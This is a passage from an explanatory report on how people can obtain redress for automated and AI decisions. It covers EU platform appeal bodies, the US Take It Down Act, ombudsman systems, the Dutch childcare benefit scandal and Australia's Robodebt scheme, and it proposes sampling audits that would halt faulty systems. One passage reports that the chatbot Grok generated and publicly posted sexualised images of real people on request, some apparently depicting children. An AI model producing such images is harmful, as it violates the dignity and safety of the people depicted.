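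The Commission's original proposal differed from the current system. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) traces the idea to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which players acting as platforms made more accurate decisions when players acting as users could appeal to an outside body. In the experiment, users had to pay a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the result was binding. EU legislators then made the results non-binding and the fee optional, and competition drove fees down. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the current European system works.

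Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry partnership of platforms, which pay for these appeals, but their argument about incentives is sound. Suppose two bodies each charge platforms €100 per case, and one rules for users 50% of the time and the other 70%. Users who know this will choose the second, and its income will grow. The DSA forbids linking reviewers' pay to the outcome, but a body can still see that ruling for users more often brings it more cases. In consumer arbitration, the company usually picks the provider, so providers have an incentive to favor companies instead.

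The incentive may be even stronger at a new body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which announced that platforms "will pay the costs for decisions found against them". If it charges nothing when the platform wins, it earns money only by ruling for users.

There is no good evidence yet that any appeal body is biased. Appeals Centre Europe sides with the platform in 41% of the cases it can review, which isn't what one would expect if it simply sold favorable rulings. User Rights found the platform's assessment wrong in 72.1% of cases involving substantive legal review, but it may get different cases from Appeals Centre Europe. A regulator could test for bias by sending the same 200 disputes to every body and comparing the decisions, much as the food inspectors in Seattle scored the same kitchens.

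A better solution would be to assign disputes at random among the bodies qualified to hear them. A body could then neither gain users by being generous nor lose them to a free competitor by charging a small refundable fee. Even so, a fee may not be a good idea. A €10 fee would cost a user with an even chance of winning only €5 on average, but small obstacles put off many people with good claims, and too few people use these bodies already.

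### When the content is the harm

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online wants it removed before her colleagues see it. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, so even a favourable ruling would come too late. It also doesn't cover the platform X or disputes over whether content is illegal. Impress has accepted disputes about illegal deepfakes since September 2026, but a victim would normally turn to it only after a platform had refused to act.

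The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The victim has to sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and give contact details. She doesn't need a lawyer, a court order, or proof of who made the image.

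The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The victim can't sue the platform under the act for ignoring her request, and any penalty goes to the government. The act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or grant by mistake, so the United States has no figures comparable to the European ones.

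The duty came too late for the victims of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

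Most victims could do little except report each image to X. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said X first told her that the images of her didn't break its rules. She sued xAI in January 2026, and xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there. An unknown teenager would presumably have had even more trouble getting redress.

Changing the tool itself probably helped the most people. Under pressure from several governments, X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. These changes could prevent new images, but the old ones were still circulating and the victims received no compensation from the changes.

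The 48-hour duty would have helped only some of them. It covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, but many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. Platforms only have to look for identical copies, so a woman would have to identify each different fake of herself, and Grok could produce a new one in seconds.

Fast removal can also harm people who post lawful pictures. A platform risks a penalty if it removes an image too late, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The act gives the person who posted the picture no right to object. Someone could exploit this to suppress a genuine news photograph or satire. In copyright, where platforms also remove material on request, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in 2016 that nearly 30% of the automated takedown requests they examined were of questionable validity.

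Even so, fast removal is probably right for most sexual images. Let *p* be the chance that a request is genuine, *H* the daily harm of leaving up an abusive image and *W* the daily harm of removing a lawful one. A platform should remove the image while it investigates if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

If 30% of requests are false, *p* is 0.7, and removal is the better choice unless a wrongful removal does more than 2.3 times as much harm as leaving an abusive image up. Removing a picture of a private person would rarely do that much harm, but removing a news photograph just before an election could. The act would be safer if platforms had to hide the image within 48 hours, tell the person who posted it, and have someone review any objection within a week. In the EU, the poster can already use the DSA's complaint process.

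### Appeals about credit, jobs and benefits

Some of this would transfer well to lenders and benefits agencies. They could put a link to the appeal in the decision letter, as the DSA requires of platforms, and publish the number of decisions, appeals and reversals in a standard format.

Internal reversals would probably be less common outside online platforms. Restoring a photograph costs Meta almost nothing, while restoring a benefit costs the invented agency $5,000, so its reviewers would be under more pressure to refuse. A moderator can often judge a post in a couple of minutes from the post alone, but a benefits reviewer may need three hours and wage records that aren't in the file. An employer may have given the job to someone else by the time a rejected applicant wins an appeal.

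Appeal decisions about benefits and credit should be binding. Meta's record with User Rights shows that recommendations can achieve little when the organisation receiving them doesn't want to comply, and a claimant facing eviction can't wait for it to become more willing.

The default rule is worth copying if the resulting decisions are binding. Suppose 5,000 people appeal to an outside reviewer against the invented agency, which wrongly stopped the benefits of 1,000 of them. Defaults made up 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions. If the agency failed to send the file in the same share of cases, 3,600 people would win automatically. About 2,880 of them wouldn't be entitled to the money, and paying them would cost $14.4 million. That would be a terrible result, but an agency facing such a bill would very likely send the files.

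## Ombuds institutions and their limits

An ombuds institution is an independent office that investigates complaints free of charge. It can usually demand the records it needs, whereas platforms can obstruct an outside appeal body by withholding the disputed post. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which covers government departments and the National Health Service in England, can compel witnesses and documents much as the High Court can, but it can't make a department pay compensation.

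### From a complaint to a recommendation

Suppose the agency that wrongly stopped 20,000 awards is a British government department, and one of the people affected wants to complain about how it treated her. She first has to give the department a chance to put things right. If its answer doesn't satisfy her, she needs an MP to refer her complaint to the ombudsman, because the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967 doesn't let her go there directly. She normally has a year from when she learned of the problem.

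The office's staff then check that the complaint is within their remit, read the department's records, question officials and send provisional findings to both sides. Because they are responsible for finding the facts, she doesn't need a lawyer or a theory about what the software did. At a tribunal, she might lose because she didn't know which facts to prove.

The ombudsman asks whether the complainant suffered injustice because of maladministration. The Act doesn't define maladministration, but the term includes delay, bias, misleading advice and ignoring evidence. A department can act lawfully and still commit maladministration, for example by sending a letter that meets every legal requirement but hardly anybody can understand.

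A claimant who loses her benefit and is evicted after months of unanswered letters may need both a tribunal and an ombudsman. The tribunal decides whether the law entitles her to the missing payments, and can restore the benefit. The ombudsman generally has to leave that question to the tribunal if the claimant could reasonably go there, but can consider a complaint about the unanswered letters and the eviction. If the complaint succeeds, the ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment and a change in how the department works.

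### Investigating without a complaint

All of this starts with a complaint. If one in a thousand of the 20,000 people complained, the ombudsman would receive 20 complaints. These would probably be spread over many months and several investigators, so each could easily look like one clerk's mistake.

Many ombuds institutions can also open an investigation on their own initiative. An investigator who checked a random sample of 400 of the 100,000 stopped awards would find about 80 errors, which would put the true error rate very probably between 16% and 24%. If all the errors were among people with irregular wages, as in the earlier example, all 80 files would show irregular wages. Checking the sample would take 1,200 hours at three hours a file, and it could reveal the errors even if none of the people affected knew that anything was wrong.

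The Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman used this power to investigate Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and published the results in 2021. Its staff examined 100 claims and found that assessors and officials often failed to get or properly use evidence from claimants' own doctors, and that the same evidence sometimes changed the decision after the claimant appealed. The ombudsman called this systemic maladministration. People made these decisions, but the method would work just as well on a model's decisions, provided the agency had kept its records.

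The ombudsman in Wales has a similar power, but the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman doesn't. It can look for a wider fault once it has a complaint, but it can't open an investigation because of a suspicious statistic alone. This is a serious gap for AI harm, since the people affected often don't know they have been harmed.

An ombuds office with the power to investigate systemic problems still has to decide where to look. In Northern Ireland, the ombudsman needs a reasonable suspicion of a systemic problem, and any office has the budget for only a few such investigations at a time. The choice would be much easier if agencies had to publish their error rates.

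### When the government says no

Departments follow the great majority of the Parliamentary Ombudsman's recommendations, which usually involve an apology and a modest sum. But the government refused to pay the compensation recommended in the women's state pension case, where a modest sum would have been due to millions of people.

A 1995 law raised the age at which British women could draw a state pension from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010, and a 2011 law sped this up. Many women born in the 1950s said they had learned of the change too late to plan for it. The ombudsman examined six sample complaints on behalf of a much larger group. In 2021 it found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to the women individually, and would have done so 28 months earlier if it had made reasonable decisions.

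The final report, in March 2024, recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 for each woman who had suffered injustice. The ombudsman found injustice because the delay had denied the six women opportunities to make informed decisions about work and retirement, but it didn't find that the delay had directly cost them money. The office also took the unusual step of asking Parliament to intervene, because it strongly doubted that the department would provide a remedy.

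In December 2024 the government accepted that the letters had been late and apologised, but refused to pay compensation. It argued that about 90% of the women had known that the pension age was rising, that earlier letters would have made little difference, and that paying everyone could cost £10.5 billion. Campaigners went to court. In November 2025 ministers agreed to reconsider the decision, after the discovery of a 2007 evaluation that the minister hadn't seen. In January 2026 they again refused to pay.

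The government had a point that a flat payment to some 3.5 million women would go to many who had known all along that the pension age was rising, and that asking each of them what she knew in 2006 would take years and prove very little. But knowing that the age was rising is different from knowing one's own pension age. In a 2004 survey for the department, only 43% of the women affected could say that theirs was 65 or between 60 and 65.

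The courts give a complainant limited help. In the *Bradley* case (2008), about failed company pension schemes, the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject an ombudsman's finding of maladministration. A minister who accepts the finding but declines to pay, as happened here, is in a stronger position.

An ombuds office's usual compliance rate is a poor guide to whether departments will follow its recommendations after a mass AI error. A department that readily pays £1,000 to one complainant may refuse to pay the same amount to 20,000, because the total would be £20 million and the Treasury would be involved.

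### An ombudsman that can bind one side

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, set up under a 2000 law, handles disputes between consumers and firms such as banks and insurers. A firm normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint. If the customer is still unhappy, an investigator looks into it and gives a view, which settles most cases. Either side can then ask for an ombudsman's final decision on what is "fair and reasonable" in all the circumstances. The decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, but a customer who rejects it can still sue.

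| | Tribunal | Parliamentary Ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Mostly the two sides | The office | The office |
| What is the test? | The law | Maladministration causing injustice | What is fair and reasonable |
| What is the result? | A binding decision | A recommendation | A decision that binds the firm if the customer accepts |

A firm that thinks the ombudsman got the answer wrong can only ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. Firms understandably dislike this, but if they could appeal on the merits, a bank with a legal department could take every customer who wins £800 to court.

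Firms also pay for the service, partly through a fee of £650 per case beyond a small free allowance, whoever wins. This encourages them to settle good complaints early, but it can also encourage them to settle bad ones. Suppose a firm thinks it has an 80% chance of defeating a £500 claim. Fighting it costs £650 plus a one-in-five chance of paying £500, or £750 on average, so the firm saves £250 by giving in. Companies that file claims in bulk for a commission can exploit this. Since April 2025 the service has charged them £250 a case after the first ten each year, reduced to £75 if the customer wins. Individuals still pay nothing, which makes this a better answer to AI-written complaints than a fee on everyone.

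### How it coped with payment protection insurance

Banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside loans and credit cards to cover the repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. They sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it or didn't know they were buying it. Salespeople following scripts and sales targets repeated the same error across millions of customers, much as a faulty model would.

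In the year to March 2014 the ombudsman received almost 400,000 complaints about PPI. It took on more than a thousand new staff, used standard questionnaires to collect the same information in every case, and charged firms an extra fee on PPI cases to pay for the expansion. Even so, some customers waited more than two years.

Hiring alone, even on that scale, could not have dealt with the problem. In 2010 the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority, introduced rules on how firms should assess PPI complaints. Firms also had to look for recurring causes and consider whether to contact customers who hadn't complained. The banks challenged the rules in court and lost in April 2011. From then until the end of 2019, firms paid out about £38 billion. The ombudsman received roughly two million PPI complaints, a small fraction of the number the firms handled themselves.

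The ombudsman's decisions in individual cases set the standard for a fair answer, and the regulator made firms apply it to people who never reached the ombudsman. Each body would have achieved far less without the other. But the banks fought for a long time before paying, and most customers had to make a claim.

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms that would make this division of labour more formal, and the government has been taking them forward in 2026. They would make it easier for the Financial Conduct Authority, the current regulator, to declare a mass redress event, suspend the usual complaint deadlines and set up a scheme for everyone affected. The regulator has already suspended deadlines for complaints about commission on car loans. If one of the regulator's rules was unclear, the ombudsman would have to ask the regulator what it meant, and a firm that had complied with the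 relevant rules would count as having treated the customer fairly. Complaints would also be subject to a general ten-year limit.

Handling a mass event once, with one set of rules, is better than deciding 400,000 complaints a year. The change to the fairness test is more questionable, because regulators write rules before they know how a product will fail. A lender could follow every rule on testing its credit model and still refuse thousands of people because of a fault regulators didn't anticipate. The ten-year limit could also exclude people who discover late that software treated them unfairly, unless the exceptions are generous.

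### The Dutch report of 2017

The Netherlands had an ombudsman with wide powers of investigation, who found the injustice early and described it accurately. The families still waited.

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the childcare benefit of the parents who used it. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on 232 of these families, titled *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (fair play, not power play). He found that the authority had stopped payments without first examining each family's situation, had repeatedly asked for documents without making clear what was missing, and had left parents waiting for answers to their objections far beyond the legal deadlines. Some had fallen into debt or given up work. In his view, the authority had treated the parents as suspects because of the agency they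 used.

Van Zutphen recommended that the authority apologise to the parents and compensate them. He also wanted it to examine individual circumstances before stopping anyone's benefit in future. The government accepted much of the criticism but didn't compensate the families.

The ombudsman could not overrule that decision, and the courts gave parents little help. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted a strict reading of the benefit law, which could require a parent to repay the whole year's benefit if she couldn't prove a small part of her childcare costs. Van Zutphen could call the treatment unfair, but the authority could reply that judges had approved the repayments.

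Officials also knew more than they disclosed. In March 2017, five months before the report, a lawyer inside the tax authority had advised it in a memo to compensate these parents. Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. An official committee recommended payment in November 2019, only after persistent work by a few MPs, journalists and the parents' own lawyer, and the first of these families got money that December.

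The 232 families were also a tiny part of the scandal. The authority had treated tens of thousands of other parents similarly, and it used a risk-scoring model to select some of them for checks. The report covered a decision by officials about one agency's customers and didn't examine that model. The ombudsman had no power to make the authority search for other families in the same position. Australia's ombudsman had a comparable problem with Robodebt, which it investigated the same year without settling whether the scheme was legal.

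### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

*AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), an early white paper on the subject from the University of California, Berkeley, called on governments and companies to create ways for individuals and groups to seek redress for AI harm. That call does not specify which institution should provide redress. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, suggested that the British government explore setting up an AI ombudsman.

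The most substantial recent proposal, from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, is for a regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee of MPs and members of the House of Lords concluded that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI harm. The report contains 59 findings, 20 of them recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

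The committee's first main criticism of the present system of redress is that nobody coordinates the many regulators that deal with some AI harms, which leaves gaps where people "will not be able to get redress". Its second is that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that the right to an effective remedy is in danger because people can't see how AI contributed to a decision and lack effective ways to challenge it.

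It calls for a new AI law with duties for everyone in the supply chain, an obligation to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and stronger safeguards for automated decisions. The "mere presence" of a human wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. A single independent statutory body would write codes of practice, monitor harms, punish wrongdoing and serve as the "central point of contact for raising concerns" about AI.

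A contact point offers much less than an ombudsman. The summary says the new body could sanction companies, but doesn't say that it would decide individual complaints or order compensation. A woman whose benefit had stopped could report the agency, and the regulator could fine the supplier, but she might still receive no compensation. If ministers adopt the idea, the law should specify who decides her case after she makes contact.

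The government had two months to respond. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which ten campaigners and researchers signed, complained on 17 November that the government had missed the 14 November deadline. The group was still publicising the letter on 1 December. Privacy International, whose director of strategy also signed, reports that the government has made no commitments.

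In evidence to the Joint Committee in February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended regulation by sector and argued that existing legal responsibilities apply whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. On 23 September 2026, he wrote to another parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

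That is broadly true, but people with a legal claim can't always pursue it. At the Joint Committee's hearing with regulators the same month, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at identifying black faces, didn't recognise him. Discrimination law already applied, but he struggled to find any route to redress except a court case, which he could afford only because the commission supported him. A free ombudsman with power over the company would have suited him far better.

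### One AI office, or AI expertise in every office

The UK has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. It also has separate ombuds offices for finance, housing, local government and other sectors. The best argument for a single AI office is that it could see patterns that separate offices would miss. If one company's faulty model led to three complaints at each of 13 offices, each office might treat its three as unrelated, while a single office would have 39 complaints about the same product.

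A single ombuds institution would also cover people who fall between sectors. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* points out that a client of a regulated law firm has an established complaints process, while someone who gets bad advice directly from an AI legal tool may have none. Specialists are also scarce, so one well-paid team of 20 is easier to recruit than 13 teams of five, and probably better.

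At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator because they can do great good and great damage. The comparison works well for approving products before release, which none of the three regulators at the hearing could do. It works less well for complaints, because a patient who receives bad treatment usually complains about the hospital.

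The argument for existing offices is that a complainant often doesn't know AI was involved, so she can't know to go to an AI office. If her benefit stops, she'll complain about the benefit, and whoever handles her complaint needs to understand benefits at least as well as software. Stephenson gave the example of a system that the tax authority used to find people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they hadn't permanently left. One reason was that the data missed people who had come home by crossing the land border from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland. Someone who knew how families there travel could have spotted this without training in machine learning.

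A new office might also duplicate the old ones. According to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs and peers call for “greater human rights focus” in Ombudsperson system*, the Joint Committee rejected a separate human rights ombudsperson in an earlier report because of the risk of overlap. The committee preferred to clarify the existing ombudsmen's responsibilities and review the rule that complaints must go through an MP. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had similarly opposed creating a new AI regulator but thought the existing regulators would need guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*.

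Existing offices would need more funding to develop this expertise. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small increase due this year. Stephenson described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 AI and machine learning experts, while a small ombuds office might struggle to hire one.

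The arguments for a central office mostly concern finding patterns and sharing expertise, while those for existing offices concern deciding complaints. So it seems best to leave each complaint with the office that knows the sector, and to give all the offices a shared technical team and a common record of complaints, searchable by supplier and model. The team could test the software once and send its findings to every office with an affected complainant. It could also take complaints that belong to no sector, such as those about AI legal tools.

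This would work only if the offices recorded which system was involved. Complainants usually don't know, so the agency would have to disclose it whenever an ombudsman opened a case. The offices would also need the power to investigate without a complaint and, at least for small individual losses, to issue decisions that bind the organisation at fault. With an AI team but only the power to recommend, the Dutch ombudsman would have produced a better report in 2017, but the tax authority could still have declined to pay.

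## Correcting the faulty system as well as the single case

Suppose the invented agency wrongly stopped benefits for 20,000 people, and one of them appeals and wins. The agency pays her the $5,000 it owes her, but its model keeps misreading irregular wages and the other 19,999 people get nothing.

Systemic correction means fixing the faulty system and reopening every case it affected, including those nobody appealed. Winning an appeal doesn't usually lead to this, because the tribunal's order covers only the person who appealed. If 600 people win, the agency pays out $3 million, but if it reopens every case, it may owe $100 million. An agency under pressure to save money can pay each winner, decline to appeal the rulings so that no higher body sets a precedent, and keep using the faulty system. An Australian government department did this for more than two and a half years.

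### How Robodebt worked

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office had records of their yearly pay from employers. The department's software divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lost her job. She received benefits from January to June and correctly reported no earnings. The software spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appeared to owe 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", bringing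 the total to A$7,150, although she owed nothing.

The department had for years compared tax records with reported earnings, but before Robodebt its staff investigated the largest discrepancies themselves, often by asking the employer for details. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of discrepancies had led to a debt. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the department treated the average as her real income.

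In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. He reports that the scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, compared with 20,000 a year under the old process, though it can't have kept up that pace for long, since 40 weeks would have been enough to raise all 794,000. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million, and several people killed themselves while it was pursuing them for false debts.

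This was very simple automation. Carney thinks calling it automated decision-making is a stretch, since the department had mostly removed the people who used to check the results. Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could find the fault. A fault in a language model would be much harder to find, but an agency would have the same ways of ignoring the people who found it.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

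A person with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after an internal review. First-level hearings were private, the department normally didn't attend, and the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. It usually published second-level decisions, but a claimant who had won at the first level had no reason to appeal. So a first-level ruling against the scheme would normally become public only if the department appealed.

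Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on the tribunal, decided one of these cases in March 2017. He asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, and the submission it sent didn't answer two of the questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averages couldn't prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, yet the department didn't mention it to tribunal members in later cases.

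*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022, 431 first-level decisions questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted it. The department treated this disagreement as permission to continue. It could have settled the question by appealing, but in May 2018 someone in the department recommended against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

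The head of the appeals branch later said that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had 400 people, which works out to about 33 decisions each. They had other work, but they could have divided up the reading and passed on the important rulings. The department's most senior official had a legal duty to take account of tribunal decisions but wasn't told about them.

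Very few cases reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that one debt in 2,000 did. Based on Kyrou's figures, 545 decisions would be about one for every 1,460 debts. Many people couldn't appeal because the department put off making the formal decision that would have given them that right.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, could look at the whole Robodebt scheme. It opened an investigation on its own initiative on 10 January 2017, after a large number of complaints (*Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2023).

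The most important document was advice from December 2014 by lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how officials kept this advice from the investigators. At a meeting on 16 January, nobody from the department mentioned it. That day, an official in the department asked a lawyer whether averaging could be lawful as a "last resort", when no other information was available. The lawyer said yes, in general terms and without details of the data involved. But Robodebt used averaging routinely, so the answer did not address whether the scheme was lawful.

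The Ombudsman asked for legal advice, and the policy department eventually supplied both opinions but falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since the first one. Meanwhile, an official at the department running the scheme saw an outline of the Ombudsman's report and told colleagues they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report".

The Ombudsman's office also didn't pursue its own doubts. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reports that Louise Macleod, who led the work, couldn't persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include her team's concerns about averaging. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn later said he should have referred the department to a tribunal because he doubted that the scheme was lawful.

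The report published in April 2017 criticised how the scheme operated but left its legality unclear. A later public inquiry found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*. The department had paused the scheme in January and resumed it after the report.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, an official at the department running the scheme, for misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred no one for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used as evidence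 in a criminal court.

A law passed in 2025 requires officials to help the Ombudsman and gives the office more access to records. This should help, but the Ombudsman could have found the fault without the legal advice by choosing 50 debts at random and comparing them with the people's payslips.

### The court case and the settlement

It took a court to stop income averaging, and the government nearly avoided a ruling there too. According to Carney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), the first test case was brought in February 2019, but the government cancelled the debt in May, just before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. The government also cancelled the debt in the second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, but that case went ahead because the government wouldn't agree to pay interest on the money it had taken.

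In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, warned that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the department stopped relying on averages alone, and on the 27th the Federal Court ruled the debt in *Amato* unlawful. In 2020 the government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid. This systemic correction came about three years after Carney's ruling.

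Refunding a false debt doesn't compensate people for the years they spent trying to pay it. A group claim led to a first settlement of A$112 million. After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, published its findings. Lawyers used what it had uncovered to seek more compensation. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Those claimants are fewer than a quarter of the 526,000 people who had debts.

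Claimants should receive the money before the end of 2026, more than eleven years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to stop these payments from reducing people's benefits. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the case is appealing against a ruling that halved its A$71 million commission.

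Officials had expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion. It has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although most of this was money it had no right to collect.

### Making one ruling count for everyone

Robodebt suggests four rules for a tribunal that hears appeals against automated decisions.

A tribunal should publish its decisions, without names, so that claimants, advisers and other tribunal members can see them. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, must publish decisions that its president considers legally or administratively significant. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Most of the unpublished cases may have been routine, but every case in a mass error can look routine. A one-line public entry for each case, with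 the outcome and the reason, would show patterns that a selection of important decisions might miss.

The tribunal should also record the reason for each successful appeal. The old tribunal and the department hadn't labelled Robodebt cases, so staff spent a great deal of time finding them for the Royal Commission. They had to search files for people who had supposedly earned exactly the same amount every fortnight. If the invented agency's tribunal had a box marked "misread irregular wages", a clerk could notice the problem after a dozen appeals.

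If an agency loses a case for a reason that applies to other people, it should have to either appeal within a fixed time or apply the ruling to all of them. This rule would have forced the department to defend averaging in public in 2017. A single mistaken ruling could cost an agency millions, but the agency can appeal and suspend similar decisions while it waits. The rule also has to treat a settlement as a loss, or the agency will pay off any claimant who looks likely to win.

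The new Australian law doesn't go this far. The tribunal's president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally consider in similar cases. The tribunal can also now compel an agency to attend. Kyrou, the president, thinks an agency would in effect have to follow the panel's decision or go to court, but he acknowledges that it could avoid a panel decision by settling.

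Finally, the tribunal should be able to refer a pattern of errors to a body with the power to stop the system. In Australia, the tribunal's president must report such patterns to ministers, the agency and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that can investigate them. The first report, in December 2024, followed a ruling that the department had apparently assigned some people's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department was reasonably quick to suspend recovery of the affected debts. The council declined to investigate, and it had no power to order the department to stop. The Royal Commission had recommended a separate body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In July 2026 the government promised a framework to regulate them but gave few details.

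In 2023, Carney believed that the government's acceptance of nearly all the Royal Commission's recommendations would guarantee that Robodebt could not happen again. By 2026, he considered the changes to the tribunal necessary but quite insufficient, because so few cases reach it. If one wrong decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal, the invented agency's 20,000 errors would lead to ten cases, and a fault affecting 1,000 people would probably lead to none. A more recent failure supports his later view. From April 2022, automated cancellations of some unemployment payments didn't comply with the law, and the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone.

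### A trigger for stopping the system

A better warning would not depend on anyone appealing. Suppose the law lets an agency use an automated system as long as no more than 10% of its decisions against claimants are wrong. Every month, independent reviewers choose 50 of those decisions at random and decide them again. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, they will find five errors on average, and the chance that they find ten or more is

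P(10 or more) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(50 − *k*), summed from *k* = 10 to 50, ≈ 0.025

Ten errors would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, which is a good reason to stop the system and investigate. If the true error rate were 5%, ten errors would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 samples.

But a sample of 50 misses many serious faults. Of the awards the invented agency stopped, 20% were stopped wrongly, and a sample of 50 would contain ten or more of these errors only about 56% of the time. Monthly checks also produce false alarms. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

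Using two stages would reduce both problems. If reviewers find ten errors in 50 files, the agency could pause new decisions against claimants for two weeks while they check 200 more. If they find 30 or more errors in that second sample, the system stays off. They would find that many less than 2% of the time if the true error rate were 10%, but about 97% of the time if it were 20%. At three hours a file, the first sample takes 150 hours and the second takes 600. Since the first sample can miss a serious fault, the agency should also review a 200-file sample at least once a year.

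Reviewers must choose the right group of decisions to sample. The hypothetical model assessed a million awards and got 2% of them wrong, so a sample of all its decisions would almost certainly pass. A sample of the 100,000 awards it stopped would have a good chance of failing, and a sample of the 25,000 stopped awards that belonged to people with irregular wages would almost always fail.

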